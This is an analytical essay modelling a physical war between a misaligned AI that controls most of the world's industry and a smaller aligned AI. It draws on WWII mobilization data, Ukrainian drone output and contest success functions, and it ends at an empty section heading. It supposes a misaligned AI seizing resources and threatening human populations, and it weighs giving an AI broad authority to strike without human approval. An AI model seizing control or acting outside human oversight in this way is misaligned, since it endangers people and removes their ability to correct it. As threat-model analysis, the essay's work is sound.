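# Resource ratios and contest models for war between AI-run industrial bases

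## The question, the two sides and what counts as winning

A war between AI-run industrial bases is a hypothetical conflict in which AI systems on both sides design, build, repair and direct the forces, and a shortage of human workers or soldiers no longer limits either side. In the version examined here, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, already controls most of the world's energy, factories and materials. Later an aligned AI, one that acts on behalf of people, appears with a much smaller industrial base. The two fight a physical war over mines, power plants and factories. The question is how large a resource disadvantage the aligned side could make up for through better strategy, faster production, defensive terrain or weapons of mass destruction.

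The incumbent is the side that already controls most of the energy, factories and materials. The challenger has a smaller industrial base and resists or attacks the incumbent. Either side may consist of many AI systems, as long as they act together.

### What the two sides would be fighting with

An AI-run industrial base consists of mines, power plants, factories, robots and computing that AI systems can operate and reproduce without human labour. Reproducing them is the harder requirement. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, called this a self-sufficient AI population in January 2026: AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would need robots to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house the chips just to keep running. To grow, they would also have to mine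 high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations. In a war, every part of that chain is a potential target, because a base that loses one part and cannot replace it will gradually stop working.

Know-how also belongs on the list. In Cotra and Lee's debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings a particular machine needs, is in people's heads. If he is right, a side that captures a chip factory may still be unable to make chips.

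No AI-run industrial base exists at the end of 2026. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects automated industry to grow very fast once it gets going, but writes that the factories and machines needed to automate production "do not yet exist". Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Shipments of humanoid robots have quadrupled this year, but Sellers (2026), in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*, reports that most are still in laboratories and showrooms. Those in factories mostly load, carry and sort. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that a robot at one Chinese bearing plant needs 35 to 40 seconds for a loading cycle that a skilled worker finishes in about 15, and that humanoid robots are at least eight years away from doing welding or wiring work in car plants. Even heavily automated lines depend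 on people to maintain and troubleshoot the machines, and manufacturers say in Automation World's *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem* that they have trouble finding such staff.

Forecasts of when this will change differ widely. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Nobody has observed a war of this kind or even an economy that would fight one, so every number in an estimate has to come from theory, human industry or human wars.

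### The baseline: influence follows resources

We start with the resource ratio, R, which is the incumbent's usable resources divided by the challenger's. Military power still rests on industrial capacity, as Binder points out, and an automated economy could build an arsenal without defence workers and use it with ever fewer soldiers. A more formal reason to start with R comes from an argument about AI and the long-run future.

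*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out the premise that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans with aligned AI working for them has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that remains useful whatever one later decides to do with it. In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by playing what the opponent could have played. Christiano explained to a commenter that the aligned AI finds its moves by using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used, not by watching the unaligned AI and copying it.

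Suppose, as Christiano does at the start of the post, that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Jessica Taylor had supplied the reasoning in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*:

1. Divide the humans into 99 groups, each with 1% of the resources. There are now 100 players of equal size, one of which is the unaligned AI.
2. Assume that each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does. Nothing then distinguishes the players, so by symmetry each can expect the same amount of influence.
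3. The total is fixed, so each player expects one hundredth of it, and the 99 human groups together expect 99%.

The 99% figure is a lower bound, because the human groups can do better by working together, for instance to shut down the unaligned AI.

This result is comforting for an aligned majority, but the same steps give a grim result for an aligned minority. If the incumbent has 100 units of resources and the challenger has 10, we can divide the incumbent into ten blocks of 10 units, which makes the challenger one of eleven equal players. Its expected share of influence is then 1/11, or about 9%. Because the ten blocks belong to a single side that can coordinate, this share is a ceiling for the challenger, whereas the majority's share was a floor. Solving alignment does not by itself change this, because it only puts the challenger on equal terms per unit of resources, and the incumbent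 has ten times as many units.

The argument depends on premises that may not hold in a real war. One is that both sides use a unit of resources equally well. Another is that the prize is fixed, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A third is that the challenger's whole base is equivalent to a tenth of the incumbent's, but a base of 10 units may be too small to contain a chip industry at all. The challenger can expect more than 9% only if a premise fails in its favour.

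### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano's post lists ways the assumption could fail. He was looking for ways a *small* unaligned AI might get more than its share. Here the unaligned AI is the large side, so most items on the list add to a lead it already has.

The most important asymmetry for a physical war is that people are fragile and want to stay alive. The challenger exists to protect them, and the incumbent may have no use for them. The challenger must therefore put some of its output into food, clean air, shelter and city defences, which don't win battles. If, for illustration, these take 3 of its 10 units, it fights with 7 units against the incumbent's 100, and the ratio rises from 10 to about 14. The incumbent can also use, or threaten to use, weapons that kill people and leave machines intact, and the challenger has no equivalent threat. The challenger could reduce its disadvantage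 by moving people into deep shelters before the fighting starts, if it has time and they agree to go.

People also have preferences besides survival and influence, as Lukas Finnveden noted when he sorted the exceptions in a comment on Christiano's post. They will not accept every means of winning. Another commenter, Wei Dai, gave the extreme example of an unaligned AI that might gather resources most efficiently by running computations that suffer, and might even choose that method so that an aligned opponent could not copy it. Christiano replied that he was unsure whether this was possible. More ordinary examples in war include strip-mining a region where people live and burning fuel without regard to the climate.

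Wei Dai's broader worry was that oversight creates a tension between respecting users' short-term wishes, including their mistakes, and competing over the long term with an opponent under no such restraint. Christiano answered that the wish the AI should respect is something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leaves the AI free to plan. I think the size of this handicap in practice depends mostly on how much authority people give the AI. Having to wait for human approval of each strike would make an aligned AI slower than its enemy. A broad mandate would remove that delay, but it would be dangerous if people were wrong about the AI being aligned.

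Real conflicts are not zero-sum, because fighting can destroy the prize, and this exception can help the smaller side. Finnveden pointed out that a threat to destroy value can be a bargaining tool, with unpredictable results, and that small groups have less reason than large ones to contribute to public goods such as a low risk of extinction. A challenger with 10 units could in principle exploit the fact that the incumbent has 100 units to lose. Threats against populations are the most extreme case. Such threats are difficult for a challenger that also cares what happens to the people living among those units, whereas Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

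All of this is reasoning from a blog post and its comments. It shows which side each asymmetry favors, but gives almost no indication of how much. On balance the asymmetries work against the challenger, so an estimate based on the raw ratio of 10 to 1 probably overstates the challenger's chances.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much thinking on AI policy assumes a sufficiently more advanced AI would confer this advantage, and proposes to check the possible pathways to it one at a time.

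A lead in resources is not automatically a decisive strategic advantage. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry stresses that such an advantage depends on the situation, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since it perhaps requires that no existing or future attack can dislodge the dominant power. An AI that wrecked civilisation and perished in the process would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

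An incumbent with 100 of the world's 110 units may or may not be able to defeat a challenger with the other 10. If it can, the challenger survives only as long as the incumbent leaves it alone. If it can't, something about the challenger's position, such as its weapons, its terrain or the resources needed to dislodge it, is enough to withstand an opponent with ten times its resources. The estimate has to find, among other things, the value of R that separates these two cases.

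### Surviving and dislodging

The challenger can aim either to survive, which means preserving its own industrial base, or to dislodge the incumbent, which means taking control of energy, factories and materials from it. Mutual ruin achieves neither aim, because the challenger is destroyed too.

The 9% from the symmetry argument is the challenger's expected share, which is not necessarily its chance of winning. Very different wars can produce the same expected share of 1/11. If the fighting continues until one side owns everything, the challenger has a 1 in 11 chance of being that side, so its chances of surviving and of dislodging the incumbent are both 9%. If the two sides instead settle behind a border that neither can cross, the challenger keeps its 10 units out of 110 for good, so it is certain to survive but never dislodges the incumbent. This stalemate is a success if the challenger's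 aim is to survive and a failure if its aim is to dislodge the incumbent, and a formula that allows only for a winner and a loser cannot represent it.

The same facts can also push the two chances in opposite directions. Mountains, tunnels and long distances make the challenger harder to destroy, and they do as much for the incumbent once the challenger has to come out and attack. Deterrence is similarly lopsided. A post on the blog Cold Takes about how AI systems might defeat humanity imagines an "AI headquarters" with enough destructive potential that others hesitate to attack it, as is true of many fairly small countries today. Such countries survive next to much stronger neighbours, and they do not go on to conquer them. (In the post it is the hostile AI that shelters in this way, but the logic works for either side.)

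A chance of surviving also means little unless the period is stated, whereas dislodging an opponent has an end point. A challenger that holds out for two years may be overrun in the fifth, and if either industrial base is growing, the resource ratio will have changed by then.

### A challenger outweighed ten to one

The running example is still an incumbent with 100 units and a challenger with 10, so R = 10. A unit is a fixed bundle of energy, factory capacity and materials, and both sides start with the same technology. A head start of a little over three years is enough to produce this ratio if both sides begin at the same size and fully automated industry doubles about once a year, as Binder estimates.

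The first step in the estimate is to measure R in resources that each side can turn into weapons. The second is to choose a formula that converts R into a chance of winning, and to check it against a model of attrition in which both sides keep producing. The third is to account for strategy and skill, terrain and fortification, the cost of destroying well-protected targets, faster growth, and weapons of mass destruction, any of which might offset a disadvantage in resources. The last is to test the result against wars that weaker powers won or survived, after correcting for how AI-run industry differs from a human society at war. Each step needs two answers, one for surviving and one for dislodging the other side.

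## Measuring the resource ratio and how fast industry becomes weapons

A war uses only part of an industrial base. In the running example, some of the incumbent's 100 units and the challenger's 10 keep machines working, some supply people, and some stand guard far from the fighting. A simple formula for one side's usable resources, U, in a war that lasts T years is

U = W + T × s × Y

Here W is the initial stock of weapons, Y is the industrial base's annual output, and s is the share of that output left for this war after all other uses. R is the incumbent's U divided by the challenger's.

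### What to count

Physical quantities are the best measure of Y, because two hostile AI-run bases would have no common market to set prices. Four inputs cover most of what such a base needs to make weapons: energy, materials such as steel and silicon, machine tools (the lathes, mills and presses that shape parts, including parts for new machine tools), and computing to design weapons and direct factories and forces. Averaging the four can hide a shortage, because if every weapon needs them in fixed proportions, the scarcest input limits how many weapons a base can make. A challenger with a tenth of the incumbent's electricity, steel and computing but only a twentieth of the incumbent's machine tools can make only a twentieth as many weapons until it builds more machine tools.

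The ratio between the same two coalitions depends on what one counts. In *The economics of World War II*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1998) finds that from 1942 to 1944 the Allies made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, 3.1 times as many guns, 4.7 times as many tanks and 5.5 times as many major warships. The Allies' combined GDP in those years was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of the Axis.

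Weapons stocks matter most at the start of a war. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988) reproduces an estimate by Raymond Goldsmith that values every country's munitions at 1944 US prices. By his estimate, Germany made about $2.4 billion worth a year from 1935 to 1939, as much as the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union combined. Those three countries and France together had well over twice the GDP of Germany and its partners in 1938, so a forecast based only on GDP would have badly misjudged the first campaigns.

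### What to subtract

An industrial base must use some of its output for upkeep before it can make weapons with the rest, because it shrinks if it stops replacing worn-out machines. According to Harrison, depreciation and indirect taxes together came to more than a fifth of gross national product in the wartime United States. An AI-run base would pay no such taxes, but it would have to replace robots and chips as well as buildings and power lines.

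Consumption is the second subtraction, and it falls mainly on the challenger, at 3 of its 10 units in the earlier illustration.

Guarding other places also reduces what a side can send to the fight. Harrison assumes that Germany kept 90% of its armed forces on the eastern front from 1941 to 1943 but only two-thirds in 1944 and 1945, when it was also fighting the western Allies on land. In 1944 the Soviet Union had 1.3 times as many people under arms as Germany had in total, but 1.9 times as many as Germany had in the east. An incumbent with several enemies, or with mines and power plants scattered over the planet, would face the same problem. If the challenger is its only enemy and can reach only a few of its sites, the incumbent can leave the rest almost unguarded.

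### GDP, capability indices and Beckley's net measure

Researchers rarely have inventories of machine tools for every country, so they use indices to compare national power. The simplest is GDP, the market value of a year's output. It sets an upper limit on what a country could devote to war, but it includes much that no army can use.

The Composite Index of National Capability averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Because headcounts make up a large part of the index, populous countries score highly even when most of their output goes to keeping people alive.

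In *The Power of Nations* (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley criticised both measures for adding up gross resources and leaving out what a country spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. As a rough net measure he multiplies GDP by GDP per head, because a richer population with the same total output leaves a larger surplus. He reports that this measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross indicators did. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reported that in his earlier work, material resources predicted the winner of a battle no better than a coin toss, and income per head was the best single predictor in 381 battles since 1900. Battle results can understate how much resources matter in war, though, because a side can lose many battles and still win the war by replacing its losses.

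Japan's attack on China in 1937 shows how the net measure can reverse a ranking by GDP. On Harrison's figures, China's GDP was roughly 1.4 times that of Japan and its colonies, but its income per head was less than half as high. Multiplying these ratios gives China less than 0.7 times Japan's net power. China's economy disintegrated under the attack, although the country was too large for Japan to conquer completely.

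The same formula fails for Germany and the Soviet Union. Their GDPs were about equal in 1938 and Soviet income per head was 40% of Germany's, so the formula makes Germany about two and a half times as strong. The Soviet Union won partly because it had allies, but it also mobilized like a much richer country. The result also depends on which countries and colonies are counted. If each coalition of 1942 is treated as a single country, the Axis comes out about 6% ahead with colonies and China included, but the Allies come out ahead by 2.4 to 1 if only the great powers are counted.

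An AI-run base has no income per head to use as a proxy for its surplus. Beckley's reasoning still applies, but the estimate has to subtract each cost directly.

### The ratio in the Second World War

The table combines Harrison's GDP ratios for the great powers with the share of national income each power spent on the war. The shares are at current prices, except the Soviet ones, which are at constant prices.

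| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied GDP ÷ Axis GDP | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Soviet GDP ÷ German GDP | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| United States, share for war | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Soviet Union | – | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | – |
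| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |
| Italy | 8% | 12% | 23% | 22% | 21% | – |

The top row counts the United States and the Soviet Union as Allies throughout, so before 1941 it shows potential strength. The overall ratio stayed between 2.0 and 3.1 in these years, while the shares of GDP spent on war changed much more. In 1941 the US economy was 2.7 times the size of Germany's, but multiplying GDP by the share spent on war gives the United States only a little over half of Germany's war spending. By 1943 the US economy was 3.3 times as large as Germany's and its war spending was about twice as large. Mobilization accounted for most of this change and economic growth for the rest.

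Mobilization matters most when the two economies are close in size. Harrison points out that it made little difference whether Italy mobilized 20% of its income or Japan 70%, because both economies were so small beside those of Britain and the United States. On the eastern front, Germany would have won if it had mobilized 60% and the Soviet Union only 30%. A challenger outweighed ten to one is closer to Italy's position than to the Soviet Union's, because even complete mobilization would give it only a tenth of its opponent's total resources.

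The historical shares also suggest a limit on how much of its output an economy can devote to war. Harrison estimates that, excluding imports and foreign aid, the Soviet war effort took 66% of net national product in 1942 and 58% in 1943. Germany reached 60% in 1943. Both burdens were hard to sustain. The Soviet economy "became excessively mobilized and nearly collapsed" in the first phase of the war, according to a lecture by Harrison (2019) in *World War II*. Japan's jump to 76% of its income in 1944, by the table's measure, ended in economic collapse. An industrial base that needs no workers could perhaps devote a higher share to war for a while, but it would wear out its machines.

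### How fast factories changed over

The United States made fewer than 3,000 aircraft for its armed forces in 1939. In December 1941, the first month in Harrison's series for combat aircraft, it delivered about 1,400. The monthly average was about 2,100 in 1942, 4,500 in 1943 and 6,200 in 1944. Goldsmith estimates that total US munitions output rose from $0.3 billion a year before the war to $4.5 billion in 1941, $20 billion in 1942 and $42 billion in 1944. Munitions output therefore reached 140 times its prewar level, while GDP grew by about 70% between 1939 and 1944. A country with plenty of civilian industry and almost no weapons can thus become the largest producer of weapons within about three years if nobody bombs its factories.

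Liberty ships, standard cargo ships that US yards built in large numbers, are the best-known example of production speeding up. The first took around eight months to build, and by 1943 the average was about six weeks. In the working paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn*, Thompson (1997) used the records of Calship, one of the largest yards, to show that equipment per worker rose greatly and that ship quality fell, so that more ships developed fractures serious enough to endanger the crew. Thompson argues that these two changes, together with changes in production technology, explain virtually all of the gain. Economists had long attributed it entirely to learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve with every ship they finish.

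That is probably too strong for war production in general. Across Second World War weapons, growing experience seems to account for about half of the fall in unit cost, and progress that came with time for the other half. A challenger that hopes to build faster should still plan for the extra machines, since practice alone may give it half of the improvement or less. Practice also accumulates with output, so the incumbent would get more of it.

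The Soviet Union had to convert its industry while losing territory. In 1941 it moved factories away from the advancing German army, and local managers carried out much of the move without waiting for Moscow's permission. Harrison describes how the evacuation saved the specialised arms plants. Prewar planning also helped, because civilian factories had already taken on arms orders as subcontractors and could switch over quickly. Monthly production of tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942 was about two and a half times the rate of late 1941, even though GDP fell by about a quarter from 1941 to 1942.

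The rest of the economy was in disorder by the end of 1941. Shortages of steel, coal, electricity, transport, and workers' housing and food threatened arms production itself, and restoring a rough balance took until the end of 1942. An AI-run base that moves its weapons factories to safety would likewise have to move or replace their power supply and their suppliers. Moving a drone assembly line looks feasible on this evidence, but a chip plant, with its delicate machines and many inputs, would be much harder to move.

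### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine is a more recent case of fast conversion, but the figures are uncertain. It made few drones of its own in 2022, and many people doubted President Zelensky's first public target of one million a year. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported in July 2026 that he said the country now makes 10 million a year and aims for 20 million. A month earlier, he had given 10 million as the total he expected by the end of the year, according to *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість* (Костенко, 2026). TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones* describes the 10 million as production capacity, which can be well above what factories deliver.

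Independent analysts put Ukraine's output lower, at roughly 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025, and expect 5 or 6 million in 2026, according to TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world*. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian serviceman and former member of parliament, gives a higher figure of 8 to 9 million for first-person-view drones alone, which are small craft steered through an onboard camera. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) presents that figure as the plan for 2026. The 2026 total may therefore be between 5 million and 10 million, and nobody has published an audited count.

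TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia makes 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. On these figures, Ukraine made at least twice as many drones as Russia in 2025, even by the low estimates of its output, although Russia's economy is roughly ten times the size of Ukraine's. The Russian figure comes from Russia's enemy, however, and drones are only one weapon among many. Ukraine also has outside help. Kyiv asked its partners for $60 billion in military support and investment for 2026, and the European Union approved loans of up to $104 billion. A correct R for this war would count that money and the imported parts on Ukraine's side. The challenger in the example could also choose a cheap weapon that it can make in huge numbers, but it has no outside supplier and would have to pay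 for all of it.

### Errors that distort the ratio

The most common error is to count money instead of output. In 1942 the Soviet economy was only about two-thirds the size of Germany's and devoted a similar share of income to the war, yet it made about a third more munitions by value and nearly four times as many tanks and self-propelled guns. Harrison shows one reason: the Soviet Union spent 2.6 roubles on munitions that year for every rouble of military pay, whereas Germany spent only 0.9 marks for every mark. (The very low pay of Soviet conscripts exaggerates the contrast.) The United States and China may be a present-day example. The United States has the larger military budget, but the description of the Hoover Institution's *The Arsenal of Democracy* says that China and its partners have "pulled far ahead in defense industrial capacity". The summary of UC Irvine's *The American Edge*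 makes a more limited claim, that China's industrial base is outpacing the American one in some areas. Both books argue for rebuilding US industry, and neither summary supplies a measurement.

Inconsistent definitions can create a false difference between countries. In an earlier comparison, the historian Berenice Carroll estimated that Britain devoted 64% of its income to the war by 1942 and the United States 42% at its peak, but she divided British spending by net national product and American spending by gross national product. Using consistent definitions and revised data, Harrison found that the two countries' reported war spending took similar shares. Statistics also counted US weapons shipped to allies as aid twice, once as American spending and again as British or Soviet spending.

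Captured industry usually adds less to the conqueror's economy than its prewar output suggests. By 1942 conquest and new allies had roughly doubled the Axis economy as measured by prewar GDP, from about $750 billion to $1,550 billion, but incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered. Harrison writes that Germany extracted 30 to 40% of the national product of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and much less from the farming regions of eastern Europe. At the western European rate, a challenger that seizes 10 units of industry from the incumbent should add 3 or 4 to its own total, or nothing if it lacks the know-how or spare parts to run them.

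### The ten-to-one challenger

Suppose the incumbent can commit 20% of its capacity to the war and the challenger 60%. The ratio of committed resources is then

R = (100 × 0.20) ÷ (10 × 0.60) = 20 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3

The incumbent might commit only 20% because of guard duty, investment in growth, or a low opinion of the challenger. The challenger's 60% is close to the most that any country in the Second World War devoted to war out of its own production. That share leaves 3 units for people and 1 for upkeep. If upkeep needs 2, the challenger can commit 5 units and the ratio is 4 to 1.

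Stockpiled weapons matter most early in a war. Suppose the incumbent produces 20 units a year and starts with 10 in stock, while the challenger produces 6 a year and starts with none. After one year, the incumbent has had 30 units to use and the challenger 6, a ratio of 5. After five years, the totals are 110 and 30, and the ratio has fallen to 3.7.

The challenger's advantage disappears when the incumbent also commits 60% to war, which restores the full 10 to 1 ratio. Every 10 percentage points that the incumbent adds raise the ratio by about 1.7. If the incumbent's share rises steadily from 20% to 60%, the ratio averages 6.7 to 1 over that period. The United States raised its share for war by about 31 points between 1941 and 1943, and the Soviet Union by 44 points between 1940 and 1942. At the American pace the incumbent would reach 60% in about two and a half years, and at the Soviet pace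 in under two. AI-run factories that can switch products by loading new instructions might need much less time, though nobody has tested this at the scale of a whole economy.

The challenger can also lose the advantage by neglecting upkeep. If this forces it back from 60% to 40%, the ratio rises to 5 even with the incumbent still at 20%, and to 15 once the incumbent reaches 60%.

A challenger that only wants to survive faces a ratio of 3.3 to 1 as long as the incumbent treats the war as a minor matter, which it may do for a time if the challenger stays small and unthreatening. To dislodge the incumbent, the challenger has to attack places guarded by part of the incumbent's remaining 80 units. If another 20 units of guard forces could join the defence, the ratio is 40 to 6, or 6.7 to 1, even before the incumbent mobilizes. Attacking its mines and power plants would also give it the strongest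 possible reason to mobilize. Britain and the United States mobilized only once they saw war as inevitable. A plan to dislodge the incumbent should therefore assume a ratio near 10 to 1, unless the challenger can finish the war in the months before the incumbent's factories switch to making weapons.

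## Choosing a formula that turns resources into chances of winning

To estimate the challenger's chance of winning when the incumbent commits 10 times or 3.3 times as much, we need a contest success function, a formula that turns both sides' committed resources into each side's chance of winning. Economists use such formulas for lawsuits, patent races, lobbying and sport as well as for war. As Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya explain in *Contest Functions*, they resemble the production functions that describe a factory, except that their output is a probability and one side's input lowers the other side's output. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) define conflict as parties choosing costly inputs that work against each other.

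### The ratio form

The most common contest success function is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock made popular in work on lobbying:

p = (e1 x1)^m ÷ ((e1 x1)^m + (e2 x2)^m)

Here p is the challenger's chance of winning, x1 and x2 are the resources that the challenger and the incumbent commit, and e1 and e2 measure how much each side achieves with one unit. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. If we write E for the effectiveness multiplier, e1 ÷ e2, the formula shortens to

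p = 1 ÷ (1 + (R ÷ E)^m)

At m = 0 every war is a coin toss. As m rises, a lead in resources counts for more, and in the limit the side with more effective resources always wins, as in Lanchester's attrition laws. With equal effectiveness (E = 1), the challenger's chances at the ratios from the previous section are:

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 3.3 (incumbent commits 20%, challenger 60%) | 35% | 23% | 8% |
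| R = 6.7 (another 20 units of guards join in) | 28% | 13% | 2% |
| R = 10 (both commit the same share) | 24% | 9% | 1% |

The 9% at m = 1 is the same 1/11 as in the symmetry argument. At a resource ratio of 10 to 1, the choice of m changes the weaker side's chance of winning by a factor of 24, so a forecast that doesn't state m is close to useless.

For an even chance, the challenger needs E = R whatever m is, because p is one half exactly when e1 x1 equals e2 x2. A challenger outweighed ten to one must get ten times as much out of each unit. Decisiveness does affect the multiplier needed for any other chance of winning:

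E = R × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/m)

A challenger outmatched 10 to 1 in resources needs a multiplier of only 1.1 for a 25% chance of winning at m = 0.5, but 3.3 at m = 1 and 5.8 at m = 2. For a 90% chance, it needs 810, 90 and 30 respectively. Low decisiveness (a small m) therefore helps a challenger that would settle for a small chance of winning, but it makes near-certainty almost impossible to reach.

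Many papers place the effectiveness weight outside the power, as a1 x1^m. The side with fewer resources then needs a weight of R^m for an even chance. At a resource ratio of 10 to 1 and m = 2, that weight is 100, whereas it would be 10 for the same war if the weight were inside the power. Anyone who borrows a weight from the literature therefore has to check whether it was inside or outside the power.

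### Hirshleifer's difference form

The economist Jack Hirshleifer was dissatisfied with the ratio form as a description of fighting. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two forces:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(k (x2 − x1)))

The constant k has the same role as m and sets how much each unit of the gap matters. Plotted against x1, the formula gives an S-shaped logistic curve that is steepest where the forces are equal. We can include effectiveness here too by replacing x1 and x2 with e1 x1 and e2 x2, and an even chance again requires a multiplier of R.

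Hirshleifer had two reasons for thinking this closer to military experience. First, he argued that a side gains enormously when its force goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger, so the returns to adding soldiers should keep rising until the forces are equal. In the ratio form, these returns stop rising too early. At m = 2 they peak when the weaker side has 58% of the enemy's force, and at m = 1 or below they fall from the start. As support, he cited curves that the military historian Trevor Dupuy drew from Allied and German battles of the Second World War. The curves bend close to the point of equal forces, and Dupuy attributed the small displacement from that point to the greater effectiveness of German units.

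His other reason is that in the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, even to a tiny enemy force. Hirshleifer thought a defeated side often keeps something, because finding and extracting the spoils takes the victor effort even without resistance. He expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information and weapons that stay effective, and the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted.

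With the incumbent at 100 units and the challenger at 10, the challenger's chance is 14% at k = 0.02 and 3% at k = 0.04, two of the values for which Hirshleifer drew his curves. At k = 0.02 it would have a 12% chance with no forces, so its 10 units add about two percentage points. I find that hard to believe of a challenger trying to dislodge an incumbent, though it is easier to believe of one that is only trying to survive and has somewhere to hide.

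In the difference form, the odds change when both sides grow by the same factor. If the incumbent grows to 200 units and the challenger to 20, R is still 10, but the gap widens from 90 to 180, and at k = 0.02 the challenger's chance falls from 14% to under 3%. Counting in half-units changes nothing if we also halve k. The problem would quickly affect a model of industrial bases that double every year. Ewerhart (2021) notes in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that several economists have modified the difference form because it handles changes of scale poorly. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016) constructed a family of difference-form functions that can avoid the problem in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*. Whether growth on both sides actually favours attackers or defenders is a separate question, which belongs with terrain and fortification.

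### What each form assumes

In 1996 Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions lead to which formula. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists the five that both forms share:

1. Probability: the chances lie between zero and one and add up to one.
2. Monotonicity: more effort raises a side's own chance and lowers its rivals' chances.
3. Anonymity: only the efforts matter, so two sides that swap efforts also swap chances.
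4. Consistency: a contest among some of the participants follows the same kind of rule as the full contest.
5. Independence from irrelevant alternatives: the result between some of the participants does not depend on the efforts of outsiders.

Together, these assumptions imply that each side's chance of winning is an increasing function of its own effort, divided by the sum of that function over all sides. One more assumption determines the function. Assuming that the chances stay the same when everyone's effort is multiplied by the same number gives the ratio form, while assuming that they stay the same when the same amount is added to everyone's effort gives the difference form. Effectiveness multipliers break anonymity by design, but later work derived the ratio form without assuming anonymity.

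Hwang gives an example that makes the last assumption easier to judge. Suppose two fighters have a given chance of beating one. Under the difference form, 1,001 fighters have that same chance against 1,000, while under the ratio form it takes 2,000. The ratio form seems much better here, since one extra fighter among two thousand should hardly matter, though Hwang points out that a large force may gain more than proportionally from its size. His more general formula includes both forms as limiting cases.

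However, the axioms cannot settle the choice for a war between two sides. Yu (2026) points out in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts* that these proofs work only with three or more contestants, and that counterexamples exist for two. Yu also derives a ratio-like form in which each side's effort adds to a fixed head start. If the challenger has a head start worth 5 units, perhaps because some of its factories are hidden from the incumbent, its chance of winning at m = 1 rises from 9% to 13% (15 ÷ 115).

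A more practical way to choose is to ask whether luck multiplies effort or is added to it. Jia and colleagues model each side's performance as its effort combined with a random element, and the side that performs better wins. If the random element has a suitable distribution, multiplying effort by it gives the ratio form, and adding it to effort gives the difference form. Breaking an enemy cipher, which makes an entire fleet more effective, is multiplicative luck, while a storm that sinks ten ships whatever the size of the fleet is additive. Software faults and intelligence coups in a war between AI-run forces could affect every copy of a weapon at once, which favours the ratio form.

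### Keeping survival and victory apart

Both formulas assume that somebody wins, so a stalemate needs a third outcome. Jia and colleagues report a version of the ratio form in which a side wins only if it clearly outperforms the other:

challenger wins outright = x1^m ÷ (x1^m + c x2^m)

The incumbent's chance of winning has the same form with x1 and x2 exchanged, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. The constant c is greater than 1 and is larger when a decisive victory is harder to achieve. If the incumbent has 10 times the challenger's resources, with m = 1 and c = 2, the challenger dislodges the incumbent 5% of the time and survives, by winning or drawing, 17% of the time. With c = 5, it dislodges the incumbent only 2% of the time but survives 33% of the time.

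The two forms also differ in whether anyone would choose to fight. In the ratio form, even the smallest force wins everything against an enemy that commits nothing, so neither mutual disarmament nor surrender can be stable. Hirshleifer showed that both can be stable in the difference form. Ewerhart adds two other patterns, general war and insurgency. In an insurgency, the dominant side keeps a steady force in place while the weaker side alternates unpredictably between doing nothing and attacking in strength. The insurgent's attack must exceed the standing force it meets, after adjusting for effectiveness. A challenger with 6 units for war could do this only if the incumbent commits fewer than 6.

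### From one battle to a whole war

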